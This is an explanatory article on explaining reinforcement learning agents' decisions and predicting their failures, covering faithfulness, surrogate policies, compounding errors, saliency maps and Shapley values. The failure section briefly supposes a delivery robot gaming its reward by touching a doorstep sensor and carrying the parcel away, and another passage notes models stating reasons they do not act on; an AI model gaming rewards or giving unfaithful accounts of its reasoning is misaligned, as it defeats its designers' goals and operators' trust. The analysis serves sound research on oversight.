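# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents and predicting their failures

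## Reinforcement learning agents and the parts that can be explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The system, called an *agent*, repeatedly observes its situation and acts in pursuit of an objective. Agents trained this way play Go and Atari video games and control robots. Most of them store what they have learned in a neural network as a large set of numerical weights, and a person who inspects the weights learns almost nothing about what the agent will do next.

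Explainable reinforcement learning research tries to explain why reinforcement learning agents act as they do. Related work, much of it on robots and language-model agents, looks for signs that a run is going wrong or identifies the step that caused a run to fail. Both serve an *operator*, the person who supervises the agent and can accept, stop or correct its actions. The operator needs an explanation that describes the agent accurately and helps predict its errors, but an explanation can do one without the other.

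### A delivery robot at a junction

A small invented example is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. A delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel. The short route to the customer takes 2 steps but has a 10% chance of a fall that prevents the delivery. The long route takes 6 steps and is safe. The designer gives the robot 20 points for delivering the parcel and subtracts 1 point for each step and 50 for a fall.

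A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *observation* is the part of it that reaches the agent. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory lesson on reinforcement learning, draws this distinction at the start. It matters for explanation because an agent can't act on what it doesn't observe. If the floor is wet and the robot has no sensor for that, the wet floor is part of the state but can't be one of the robot's reasons for turning left. An *action* is what the agent does at a step, such as turning left. A *reward* is the number that the environment returns after the action. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may always give the same action for the same state, or it may give each action a probability, in which case the agent chooses at random according to those probabilities. A *trajectory* is the record of one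 run, with states or observations, actions and rewards in order: $\tau = (s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$.

The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Since chance enters, the quantity to maximise is an average over the trajectories that the policy could produce, the *expected return*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

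The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives rewards less weight the later they arrive. Setting it to 1 turns discounting off.

Suppose any fall happens on the second step, so the robot loses points for both steps whether or not it falls. Without discounting, the short route yields 18 points nine times in ten and −52 points once in ten, for an average of $0.9 \times 18 + 0.1 \times (-52) = 11$. The long route always yields $20 - 6 = 14$ points, so the robot should take the long route.

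If $\gamma$ is 0.9 instead, the short route is worth 9.8 and the long one about 7.1, because the long route delivers the parcel four steps later and the 20 points are discounted more. The short route is now the better choice, even though the building, the rewards and the risk of falling have not changed. An observer who saw the robot turn into the short route could not tell from the movement alone whether it had made a mistake or was using a different discount factor.

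The totals 11 and 14 are *action values*, or Q-values. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return (total future reward) from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. It is an average, and no single run on the short route scores 11. Some methods explain a choice by splitting its action value into different types of reward.

### Networks, demonstrations and language models

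The robot's problem is small enough to write out in full. When the observations are camera images, there are far too many states to list, so *deep* reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy. During training, the algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy, records the trajectories, and adjusts the network's weights so that actions whose return was higher than expected become more likely. In another family of methods, which includes the deep Q-network, the network learns to estimate action values and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Both procedures produce a set of weights but no reasons for the agent's actions.

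Many systems that act in sequences learned some or all of their behaviour without reinforcement learning. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, typically learn by imitation. Training makes the model assign higher probability to the actions in a large set of demonstrations, as *RL²-VLA* (2026) explains. These demonstrations can total tens of thousands of hours, according to *RL Token* (2026), which starts from a model that issues 50 actions at a time to cover one second of movement. Good demonstrations of high-precision tasks are hard to collect in bulk, and the paper uses reinforcement learning to improve on what imitation alone achieves. Language-model agents first learn to predict text that people wrote, and developers often add reinforcement learning afterwards. A single run of such an agent may contain dozens or even hundreds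 of reasoning, communication and tool-use steps, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

An agent's training history limits which explanations of its behavior can be true. If a robot prefers a short route, "it expected more reward that way" may be correct for a policy that learned from reward. But if the policy learned purely by imitation, no reward shaped it, and a correct explanation of how it came to prefer the short route would be that the people who steered the robot during data collection took that route in their demonstrations.

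### What an explanation can be about

"Why did the robot do that?" can call for different kinds of explanation. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations of the decision sequence, the agent's algorithm and the agent's environment. Slightly finer distinctions are useful for the delivery robot.

Someone may want an explanation of a single action, such as why a robot just turned into the short route. An answer would cite what the robot observed or the reward it could gain. A prospective buyer cares more about the whole policy, including when the robot generally takes the short route and what it does when its battery is low. An engineer may ask about the learning process. Perhaps the robot came to prefer the short route because it trained on dry floors, where falls were rare.

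An explanation may also need to cover the environment, including any difference between the world and the agent's model of it. In the example, the short route is better whenever the chance of a fall is below about 5.7%. A robot whose internal model wrongly set that chance at 2% would value the short route at 16.6 and take it. Its arithmetic would be correct, but an explanation that gave only the action values would leave out the error in the 2% estimate.

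Researchers have studied some of these objects much more than others. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled the categories of three surveys and counted 192 papers on explaining policies and 105 on explaining single actions, compared with 17 on learning, 11 on particular trajectories and 3 on what the agent is optimising. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, covers more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to categorise them.

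Rachum and colleagues also argue that the usual list is incomplete. They describe a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of queries. Explaining any one of those choices would miss the problem, since the song itself is fine. Explaining the entire policy would obscure the fault among everything the recommender does right. The recurring pattern is what needs explaining. They call such a pattern a *behaviour* and define it as any function $m$ that takes a policy and returns a number, larger when the policy shows the pattern more strongly. For the delivery robot, $m$ could be the average probability of taking the short route over a fixed collection of junction observations. "Why does it keep cutting through there?" then becomes "why is $m(\pi)$ high?" The paper offers only the definition and proposals for adapting three existing methods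 to it, so it makes the question more precise but mostly leaves open how to answer it. Still, operators complain about patterns far more often than about single actions, and it is odd that the field had no formal name for them.

### Whether an explanation is true of the agent

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a policy that was not designed to be readable, such as a heat map over the camera image or a generated sentence. An *interpretable policy* has a form that a person can read directly, such as a few rules or a small decision tree.

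Decision trees can learn to control an agent, or they can imitate a network so that people can read the tree instead. Saulières puts both kinds under one heading, but only the imitating kind is a *surrogate policy*, and this double use causes some confusion. An operator needs to know whether the tree or the network controls the robot, because a tree that controls the robot is the policy itself, while a surrogate is a post-hoc explanation and may be wrong.

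*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the *faithfulness* of an explanation, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision, from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. The paper is about language processing, but its terms apply unchanged to agents. A text generator that learned from human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training ensures that they reflect how the explained model works. Jacovi and Goldberg add that even the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested.

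The common test for a surrogate is *fidelity*, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the original. Fidelity is easy to measure, but even perfect fidelity does not prove faithfulness, because two models can reach the same decisions in different ways. Suppose a tree for the delivery robot sends it the long way whenever the floor is wet, and this matches the network's decisions on every recorded run. The network could be responding to the glare of ceiling lamps on the wet tiles. If so, when somebody switches the lamps off, the robot will walk onto a wet floor that the tree predicts it would avoid.

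An explanation can help people do better work without being a true account of the model, so truth and usefulness need separate tests. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, although every highlight was false as an account of the model. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's computations is perfectly faithful, but no operator could use it to predict a fall.

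The same gap exists when an agent writes out its reasoning before it acts. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy really selects its action. In their example, a car changes lanes and gives a fallen tree as the reason. If the reason is faithful, removing the tree from the picture should keep the car in its lane. A match between the stated reason and the correct one is weaker evidence of faithfulness than this kind of test. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language-model policy to decide when to intervene. The type of intervention the model stated matched the labelled type at a rate of 0.378 before reinforcement learning and up to 0.474 after it. The paper rightly does not describe this as a gain in faithfulness, because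 a model can learn to name the correct reason without acting on it.

No one can directly observe a model's decision process to check an explanation against it, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. These proxies can disagree across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists validating them as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. That seems the right standard for an operator, provided the range includes the situations in which the agent fails.

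### What counts as failure

Failure needs a stated criterion, and different criteria can give different verdicts on the same run. One is that the agent did not complete the task. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use this one with a time limit, so a robot that would have finished a minute later has failed. Another is that the agent broke a safety limit, which it can do while completing the task. A third is that the agent did not pursue the goal its designers intended, however much reward it collected. If the delivery robot gets its 20 points from a sensor on the customer's doorstep, it may learn to touch the sensor and carry the parcel away again. (How agents come to fail in these ways is a subject of its own.)

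A failed run is also different from a bad decision. Without discounting, the short route is the worse choice, even though it ends in a delivery nine times in ten.

Work on failure divides by timing. *Failure prediction* estimates, before the outcome is known, whether a run will fail. *Failure detection* recognises that a failure is happening or has happened. Researchers do not use the two terms consistently. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, defines failure detection as judging at each step, from the run so far, whether the policy will fail if it carries on for the remaining steps, which is prediction by the definition above. Römer and colleagues set up nearly the same problem and call it prediction. *SAFE* (2025) has "failure detection" in its title but computes a running score for how likely the task is to fail; when the score crosses a threshold,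 the robot stops or a person takes over. A method's label is therefore less useful than how early its warnings come. Agia counts a warning at any step of a failed run as a success for the detector, so a detector could score perfectly on that count even if every warning came too late to prevent the failure. Agia reports the time of the warning separately.

*Failure attribution* means identifying the step that made a run fail, and sometimes the cause, after the run is over and the failure is known. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) also looks for the agent responsible when several language-model agents work together.

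Under the definition, the delivery robot's possible mistake is its turn at the junction, where the long route was open and safe, rather than the step on which it fell. The turn was an error if the objective uses a discount factor of 1. At 0.9, the short route had the higher value, so the robot chose correctly but was unlucky, and there may be no mistaken step to find.

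## Why a sequence of decisions is harder to explain than a single prediction

Much of modern explanation research developed around classifiers, such as networks that label pictures. In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues trace this focus to the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, a US military research agency, and argue that agents raise problems that classifiers do not.

Formally, a policy is a classifier that runs repeatedly. The delivery robot's network takes in an observation and returns "short route" or "long route", much as an image classifier takes in a picture and returns "cat". This is true even of a policy with memory, provided the remembered history counts as part of the input. A method that explains one output could therefore explain a hundred, one at a time. Anyone arguing that sequences need separate treatment must show what is still missing once every output has been explained.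 That argument rests on five premises, some stronger than others.

### Reasons that lie in the future

An agent often chooses an action because of what it leads to. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, might show that the robot took the long route because of some pixels around a corridor sign, but not that the long route avoids a 10% risk of falling. Baier and colleagues argue that methods of this kind can reveal which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

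A defender of the objection can correctly reply that future events don't cause the agent's choice at the junction, because the network's weights and current input determine its output, or at least the output's probabilities. This limits what we can claim when we explain a choice by its consequences. "It went the long way to avoid a fall" is literally true of an agent that predicts falls before it acts. It is true in a weaker sense of a network that learned from reward, and it may be false of one that only imitated people.

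But the reply does not help an operator judge whether the action was good. Whether "cat" is the right label depends only on the picture, but whether the short route is the right choice depends on what the robot will do along the way. Suppose further training improves the robot's footing, so that it falls on 2% of short trips instead of 10%. The short route is now the better choice, although the junction looks the same. An operator deciding whether to overrule the robot needs to know how it will behave later, which analysing the current input does not reveal.

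### Errors that change what comes next

When an image classifier mislabels one picture, the next picture stays the same. An agent's mistake can change everything it observes afterwards.

This is a matter of degree. Baier, Keane and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* reports on a September 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar's reinforcement learning group suggested that a problem loses its sequential structure when the environment has effectively no state, as when an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with fixed odds. The objection holds in that case, because one pull does not change what the next can yield.

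Length alone already makes a clean run less likely. A process that is 99% reliable at each of 100 independent steps gets through all of them without an error with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If errors are independent, an agent that makes each decision correctly 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of making 100 decisions without an error. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that labels 100 unrelated pictures. This figure doesn't predict task success, because an agent can make a mistake and repair it. At 99% reliability, the expected number of errors is one per 100-decision run, and doubling the length of the run doubles that number.

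Once errors affect later inputs, their number can grow much faster. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a run (the *horizon*), and let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's probability of choosing a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for the whole run. Then the learner $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

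$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The factor of $T^2$ arises because the learner could first depart from the expert at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of roughly $\varepsilon$ at each. After departing, it may be in states that no demonstration covered, and it could incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. The product is $T \times \varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$.

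Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do show this quadratic growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Suppose the model errs 0.1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item. If it has to use its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 4.7 expected errors over 100 items and 17.7 over 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if errors were independent. A chain in which one error makes every later item wrong, until a second error happens to reverse it, produces these numbers.

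### What 99% agreement guarantees

A surrogate policy also imitates an expert, which in this case is the agent. Suppose a decision tree agrees with the robot's network on 99% of the states the network visits in 100-step runs. Then $T^2\varepsilon = 100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is also the highest possible cost of a 100-step run, so the theorem guarantees nothing about how the tree would perform. The tree would need to agree on 99.99% of states for the theorem to limit the extra cost to 1. This is a worst case, and many surrogates will do far better.

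Researchers usually report fidelity as agreement per state. This can be very different from agreement per trajectory, which is the share of the network's runs in which the tree chooses the same action as the network at every step. With 99% agreement per state, a 100-step run contains one disagreement on average. If disagreements are independent, the tree matches the network throughout 37% of runs. That share falls to zero if every run contains exactly one disagreement, and rises to 99% if all the disagreements fall in 1% of the runs.

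How much this matters depends on how the operator uses the tree. If the operator watches the robot and uses the tree only to predict its next action, each prediction starts from the state the robot has actually reached. Errors then don't accumulate, so the objection is right about this use. Errors do accumulate when the operator uses the tree to predict a whole run in advance or lets it control the robot. Even for predicting one action at a time, high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the tree predicts the dangerous actions. If the robot makes its dangerous choices in 1% of states, a tree could miss every one of them and still score 99%.

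In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured agreement and performance for surrogates of game-playing agents. One agent, a deep Q-network, played LunarLander, in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags.

| Surrogate of the LunarLander agent | States on which it chose the same action | Return, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted score for each action) | 73.0% | 198.4% |

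The surrogate with higher agreement earned less than a quarter as much as the other. A third kind of surrogate, which computed one number and rounded it to the nearest action label, did far worse, with a return of −258.1% of the original's for another LunarLander agent. Qian and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate until the lander crashes. They also concede that fitting a single number to arbitrary action labels makes little sense, so compounding errors may not be the only cause of the poor return.

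They conclude that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a replacement controller, but less so for choosing an explanation. A surrogate that gets nearly twice the agent's return behaves differently from the agent, and a person who used it to predict the agent's bad landings would probably be too optimistic. It would be more informative to start both from the same states and count how often their runs end the same way, including the failures.

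The quadratic growth is avoidable in some cases. Ross and colleagues show that if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *learner* visits, and a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u = 5$, the tree's worst case falls from 100 to 5. The value of $u$ is small for a wrong turn that the robot can reverse and large for a fall. Their training method, DAgger, lets the learner act, records what the expert would do in each state the learner reaches, and retrains the learner on all the data so far. This suits surrogates because the expert is a network that can supply actions for any number of states. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to turn an agent's policy into a decision tree for this reason.

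A tree small enough to read may be unable to represent the network, however much data it receives. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of mismatch, including the case where a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. It measures a student's error as a squared distance between the student's and teacher's distributions over whole runs. Under the usual training objective, the trained student's error can exceed that of the best available student by a factor that grows in proportion to the horizon. Any objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness, including those that DAgger-like methods use. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) notes that the usual objective fails in this way even with infinite data, so recording more runs of the agent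 would not solve the problem.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. It trained imitators on simulated walking and running. The experts saw the simulator's full state, but the imitators saw only recent observations, so they could not always copy the experts. As runs lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, the imitators fell further behind, and the gap grew strongly under plain imitation and less under DAgger. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found that length had little effect, but those imitators could represent their experts' policies. Song and colleagues therefore suspect that an imitator's inability to copy its expert matters more than a shortage of data.

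All of this assumes discrete actions, such as "left" and "right", that can match exactly. Motor commands vary continuously, and two controllers will almost never issue identical ones, so "agrees on 99% of states" has no meaning until someone decides how close two commands must be to count as agreeing. An imitator's error can also grow faster. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that it can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$, as $2^H$.

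### Late outcomes and shared responsibility

Suppose the robot passes a charger at nine o'clock with its battery half full, accepts an extra parcel at ten, takes the long route at eleven and stops with a flat battery just short of the customer. A different choice at any of the three points would have saved the delivery. Reinforcement learning researchers call the problem of dividing responsibility among earlier actions *credit assignment*. In the Dagstuhl report, Baier and colleagues describe it as a problem for explanation too, which requires examining both what happened and what the agent expected to happen next.

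People may need to see the rest of a run before they can judge even one step. The Dagstuhl report gives the example of move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo. People first thought the move was a mistake and only later recognised it as the brilliant play that led to victory, even though Go has known rules and a finite number of positions.

Single predictions, like sequences of decisions, can depend on several factors at once. A classifier may reject a loan application because of income and debt together, and established methods can divide the credit between them. Shapley values, for instance, average how much the output changes when one feature joins each possible combination of the others. A sequence is harder to explain because changing one decision also changes what follows, whereas the income on a loan form can be changed without changing the debt. Suppose a robot skips charging at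 nine o'clock. If it had stopped to charge, it would have arrived everywhere later, and the decisions it faced at ten and eleven might never have come up. Finding out what charging would have achieved means rerunning the morning from nine o'clock, in a simulator or in the building, and doing so many times if chance plays a part.

### Choices that make sense one at a time

Sometimes an explanation has to cover an agent's whole policy. Large policies, like large classifiers, are hard to summarise. Agents pose a further problem because correct explanations of every choice may still fail to explain what the agent does overall.

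Suppose the robot heads for the charger whenever its battery is below 20% and for the customer otherwise. It repeatedly charges to 20%, leaves, drops to 19% in the corridor and turns back. The battery level correctly and completely explains each turn, but none of these explanations includes the fact that the parcel will never arrive. An image classifier can't get stuck in a loop like this, because its outputs don't determine its next inputs.

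The Dagstuhl report criticises explanations of isolated actions for missing the complexity of sequential decisions, and summaries of entire policies for often being too high-level to be helpful. Its reinforcement learning group proposed that an explanation can be local in two respects, the number of states it covers and the length of time it covers. The charging loop involves few states over a long time, while the question "When does it take the short route?" involves many states and one step in each. A request for a "global" explanation could mean one that covers many states or one that covers a long time, and the two would look quite different.

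### When the world or the plan changes

An explanation that an agent gives before it acts is partly a forecast. If the robot displays "short route, floor dry" and a cleaner mops the corridor two minutes later, a message that was true when the robot chose its route becomes misleading. Baier and colleagues point out that in sequential problems, deciding is usually separate from carrying out the decision. They ask, without answering, how a system should account for events its model did not include and how it should explain a change of plan.

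This is the weakest of the five premises as a general claim. Classifiers also receive inputs that their designers did not foresee, and a policy that reacts only to its current observation has no plan to change. When it turns back at the wet floor, it is only producing another output for another input. The premise matters for agents that plan ahead or announce what they intend to do, as many language-model agents do. When the plan changes, the operator needs to know which part of the earlier explanation is no longer true.

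The Dagstuhl report includes a proposal to compare the agent's expected return before and after each step and offer an explanation when it drops sharply. If the delivery robot falls on the short route, its expected total for the run drops from 11 points to −52. According to the report, the main drawback is that such drops mostly reflect chance events in the environment and reveal little about how the agent reasons.

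### Older roots and separate fields

Interest in explaining decisions predates deep learning. Developers of expert systems, which applied rules written by people, long considered the ability to justify a decision essential for successful deployment (Swartout, Paris and Moore 1991, cited by Baier and colleagues). Planning programs compute sequences of actions from an explicit model of a task, and researchers' explanations of these plans referred to the future from the start. In 1992 Kambhampati and Hendler described validation structures, which record why a plan is valid. A *causal link* records that one action brings about a condition that a later action needs. For example, the robot calls the lift at step 3 because step 4 requires an open lift door. In 2014 Bercher and colleagues used such links to justify single actions by their role in the plan.

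Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) generated explanations for policies in Markov decision processes, the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards that underlies reinforcement learning. Baier and colleagues say research on explaining reinforcement learning is relatively new. They treat this work as an early exception that researchers could in theory adapt to learned policies.

The overview's main criticism is that planning, robotics and reinforcement learning have each solved part of the problem without adopting the others' solutions. Planning researchers developed *model reconciliation*, which finds where the user's understanding of the task differs from the agent's and corrects the user's. Roboticists studied how a robot can move so that onlookers can tell what it intends. Reinforcement learning researchers put more effort into conveying whole policies, which planning researchers have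 neglected even though their own policies can be just as complex. Very little work has applied model reconciliation to reinforcement learning. According to the overview, all the methods it discusses could in principle be used outside the field they came from.

The evidence for isolation is convincing, but explanations that are possible in principle still take a good deal of work to produce. Causal links and model reconciliation both start from an explicit model of the task. A network that learned by trial and error may contain no such model, or none that anyone can read. Someone would first have to build one and then show that it describes what the network actually does, which is the same faithfulness problem that arises with a surrogate policy.

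## Explaining an action by the inputs that influenced it

*Feature attribution* scores each of an agent's inputs by how much it influenced the chosen action or the agent's estimate of future reward. Suppose the delivery robot now has a floor-moisture sensor, a battery gauge and a camera that reads the address on the parcel. If the robot takes the long route, an attribution might give the moisture reading a high score and the other two inputs low scores. When the inputs are pixels, the scores form a saliency map. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes such maps as the most common explanation for agents that learn from images.

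### Blurring part of the screen

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that much later work has built on or criticised. The agents played Atari games from 80 × 80 pixel frames. To find out whether a patch of the screen matters, the method blurs it, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes.

Let $I_t$ be the frame at time $t$ and $B_t$ a blurred copy of the whole frame. The mask $M(i,j)$ has its highest values around pixel $(i,j)$ and fades towards 0 further away. Multiplying the mask pixel by pixel ($\odot$) with the difference between the two copies, and adding the result to the original, gives a frame $I'_t$ that is blurred only near $(i,j)$:

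$$I'_t = I_t + M(i,j) \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

The network processes this altered frame, with all earlier frames left as they were. Its output is a list $\pi_u$ of raw scores, one per action, which a final step turns into probabilities. If $I'$ is the altered input, the saliency of the location is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

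A second map does the same for the network's estimate of future reward. Testing every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 reruns per frame. A grey square would hide the ball as well as a blur does, but it would also add edges and a colour that might affect the network's output.

The best evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what the maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with "hint pixels" along the top that encoded the move a strong player would make, and trained control agents on frames with random values there. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but could clearly do so from the maps in all three games. Of 31 students who watched a pair of Breakout agents, 35.5% judged the control agent more robust from the video alone, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps.

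Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which the team verified its maps, and that it had planted the feature itself. Its account of a strong Pong agent had no such check. While the ball approached, the map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that beat this predictable opponent. That may be right, but the test would be to change the opponent. (Pong agents can also depend on the opponent's paddle, a shortcut discussed in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025).)

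### A score for the chosen action

A network's output can change a great deal without affecting its choice. The delivery robot values the long route at 14 and the short one at 11. Suppose that hiding the parcel's address lowers both estimates by 5, to 9 and 6. The robot still prefers the long route. Now suppose that hiding the moisture reading makes the network treat falls as impossible, which raises the short route to 18 and leaves the long one at 14, so the robot switches routes. Applied to these action values, the squared-change formula gives the address $\tfrac12(5^2+5^2) = 25$ and the moisture reading $\tfrac12 \cdot 7^2 = 24.5$, so the address scores slightly higher even though hiding it didn't change the robot's choice.

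Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a method called SARFA to fix this. It first converts action values into shares that add up to 1, so that only differences between actions count. For the chosen action $\hat a$ in state $s$,

$$P_s = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{a \neq \hat a} e^{\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,\hat a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P_s - P_{s'},$$

where $s'$ is the state with one feature hidden. A large $\Delta p$ means that the feature supported this action in particular, which Puri and colleagues call *specificity*. Their other requirement, *relevance*, lowers the score of features that mainly affect how the remaining actions compare with each other. SARFA calculates shares among those actions alone, measures the difference $D$ between the shares before and after hiding the feature (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), and sets $K = 1/(1+D)$. The final score is the harmonic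 mean

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

The address now scores 0. Hiding the moisture reading cuts the long route's share from 0.95 to 0.02, so the moisture reading scores 0.97.

The relevance requirement is harder to defend for this robot. If the robot had a third route, also worth 11, that moisture does not affect, hiding the moisture reading would change how the two rejected routes compare. $K$ would drop from 1 to 0.59, and the reading's score would fall to 0.71. The formula lowers the score because the reading affects a rejected route, but the danger on that route is why the robot rejected it.

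Puri and colleagues tested their SARFA maps on 40 chess players, who solved puzzles with or without a map meant to show which pieces influenced the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess program. The players solved 56.7% of puzzles without a map and 72.4% with SARFA's. They did worse with maps from two other methods than with no map, solving 40.8% with Greydanus and colleagues' method and 24.6% with Iyer and co-authors'. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer and co-authors' method was marginally better than no map, but their own accuracy and timing figures contradict this. The study measured only how useful the maps were as hints, because a map that points to the right pieces helps a player find the right move whether or not those pieces influenced Stockfish's calculation.

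### Three questions for Shapley values

Hiding one input at a time can miss inputs that stand in for each other. If the camera also shows that the floor is wet, hiding the moisture reading alone may change nothing. Shapley values avoid this, because they also count the combinations in which the camera's view is hidden. If $v(C)$ is the output when only the inputs in $C$ are known, input $i$ out of the full set $F$ receives

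$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr).$$

An input's Shapley value depends on what $v$ measures. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that earlier applications to agents had left out performance, the return that the agent actually earns. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), they separate the agent's action, the prediction of its return and the return itself.

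Their example is a vehicle that passes two junctions, each with a sign giving a direction and a distance. The first sign points right, but turning left would be just as quick. The second points left, and turning right there takes the vehicle off the map and ends the run. Each move costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the vehicle can expect 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. These are the Shapley values of the sign's direction:

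| What the direction contributes to | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the vehicle took | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return actually earned | 0 | 2.5 |

Without information from the signs, the vehicle would turn either way with equal probability. Reading a sign adds 0.5 to the probability of the turn it took, and this credit is split between direction and distance. A prediction made without information about which junction the vehicle has reached would be 8.5 points, so the first sign lowers the prediction and the second raises it. The first sign adds nothing to the return itself because both turns are equally good. At the second junction, a random turn averages 4 points, compared with 9 when the vehicle uses the sign, so the sign adds 5 points, again split between direction and distance.

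The prediction scores can mislead someone who wants to know which inputs an agent needs. Beechey and colleagues consider a perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and every square contributes zero to it, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. Attributing the actual return instead gives the opponent's two squares the highest scores.

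The scores can also be unfaithful to the policy. In the table's calculation, distance receives exactly the same scores as direction, even if the vehicle's program never reads the distance. This happens because the method fills in hidden inputs from situations the vehicle encounters, where "10 miles" always appears with "right". Drawing the hidden values independently would give an unread input a score of zero, but it would also feed the policy combinations that never occur. Beechey and colleagues prefer to draw from real situations and stress that users must understand this assumption. For example, the robot in the wet-tile case responds to lamp glare. If glare and moisture always occur together, they share the credit equally, and an operator cannot tell from the scores which one the robot depends on.

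Each extra input also doubles the number of combinations that an exact calculation must cover. Beechey and colleagues put a 16-square Minesweeper board near the feasible limit. Camera images therefore require approximations, which are the subject of the follow-up paper *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### What people read into the maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. It surveyed 90 papers and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims in which researchers used maps as evidence about an agent. In all 46 they treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

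Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this kind on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects or change the score directly. Blurring produces frames that the game could never display, and changing the game directly avoids this problem. They repeated the tests with three types of saliency map, based on blurring, gradients and masking whole objects.

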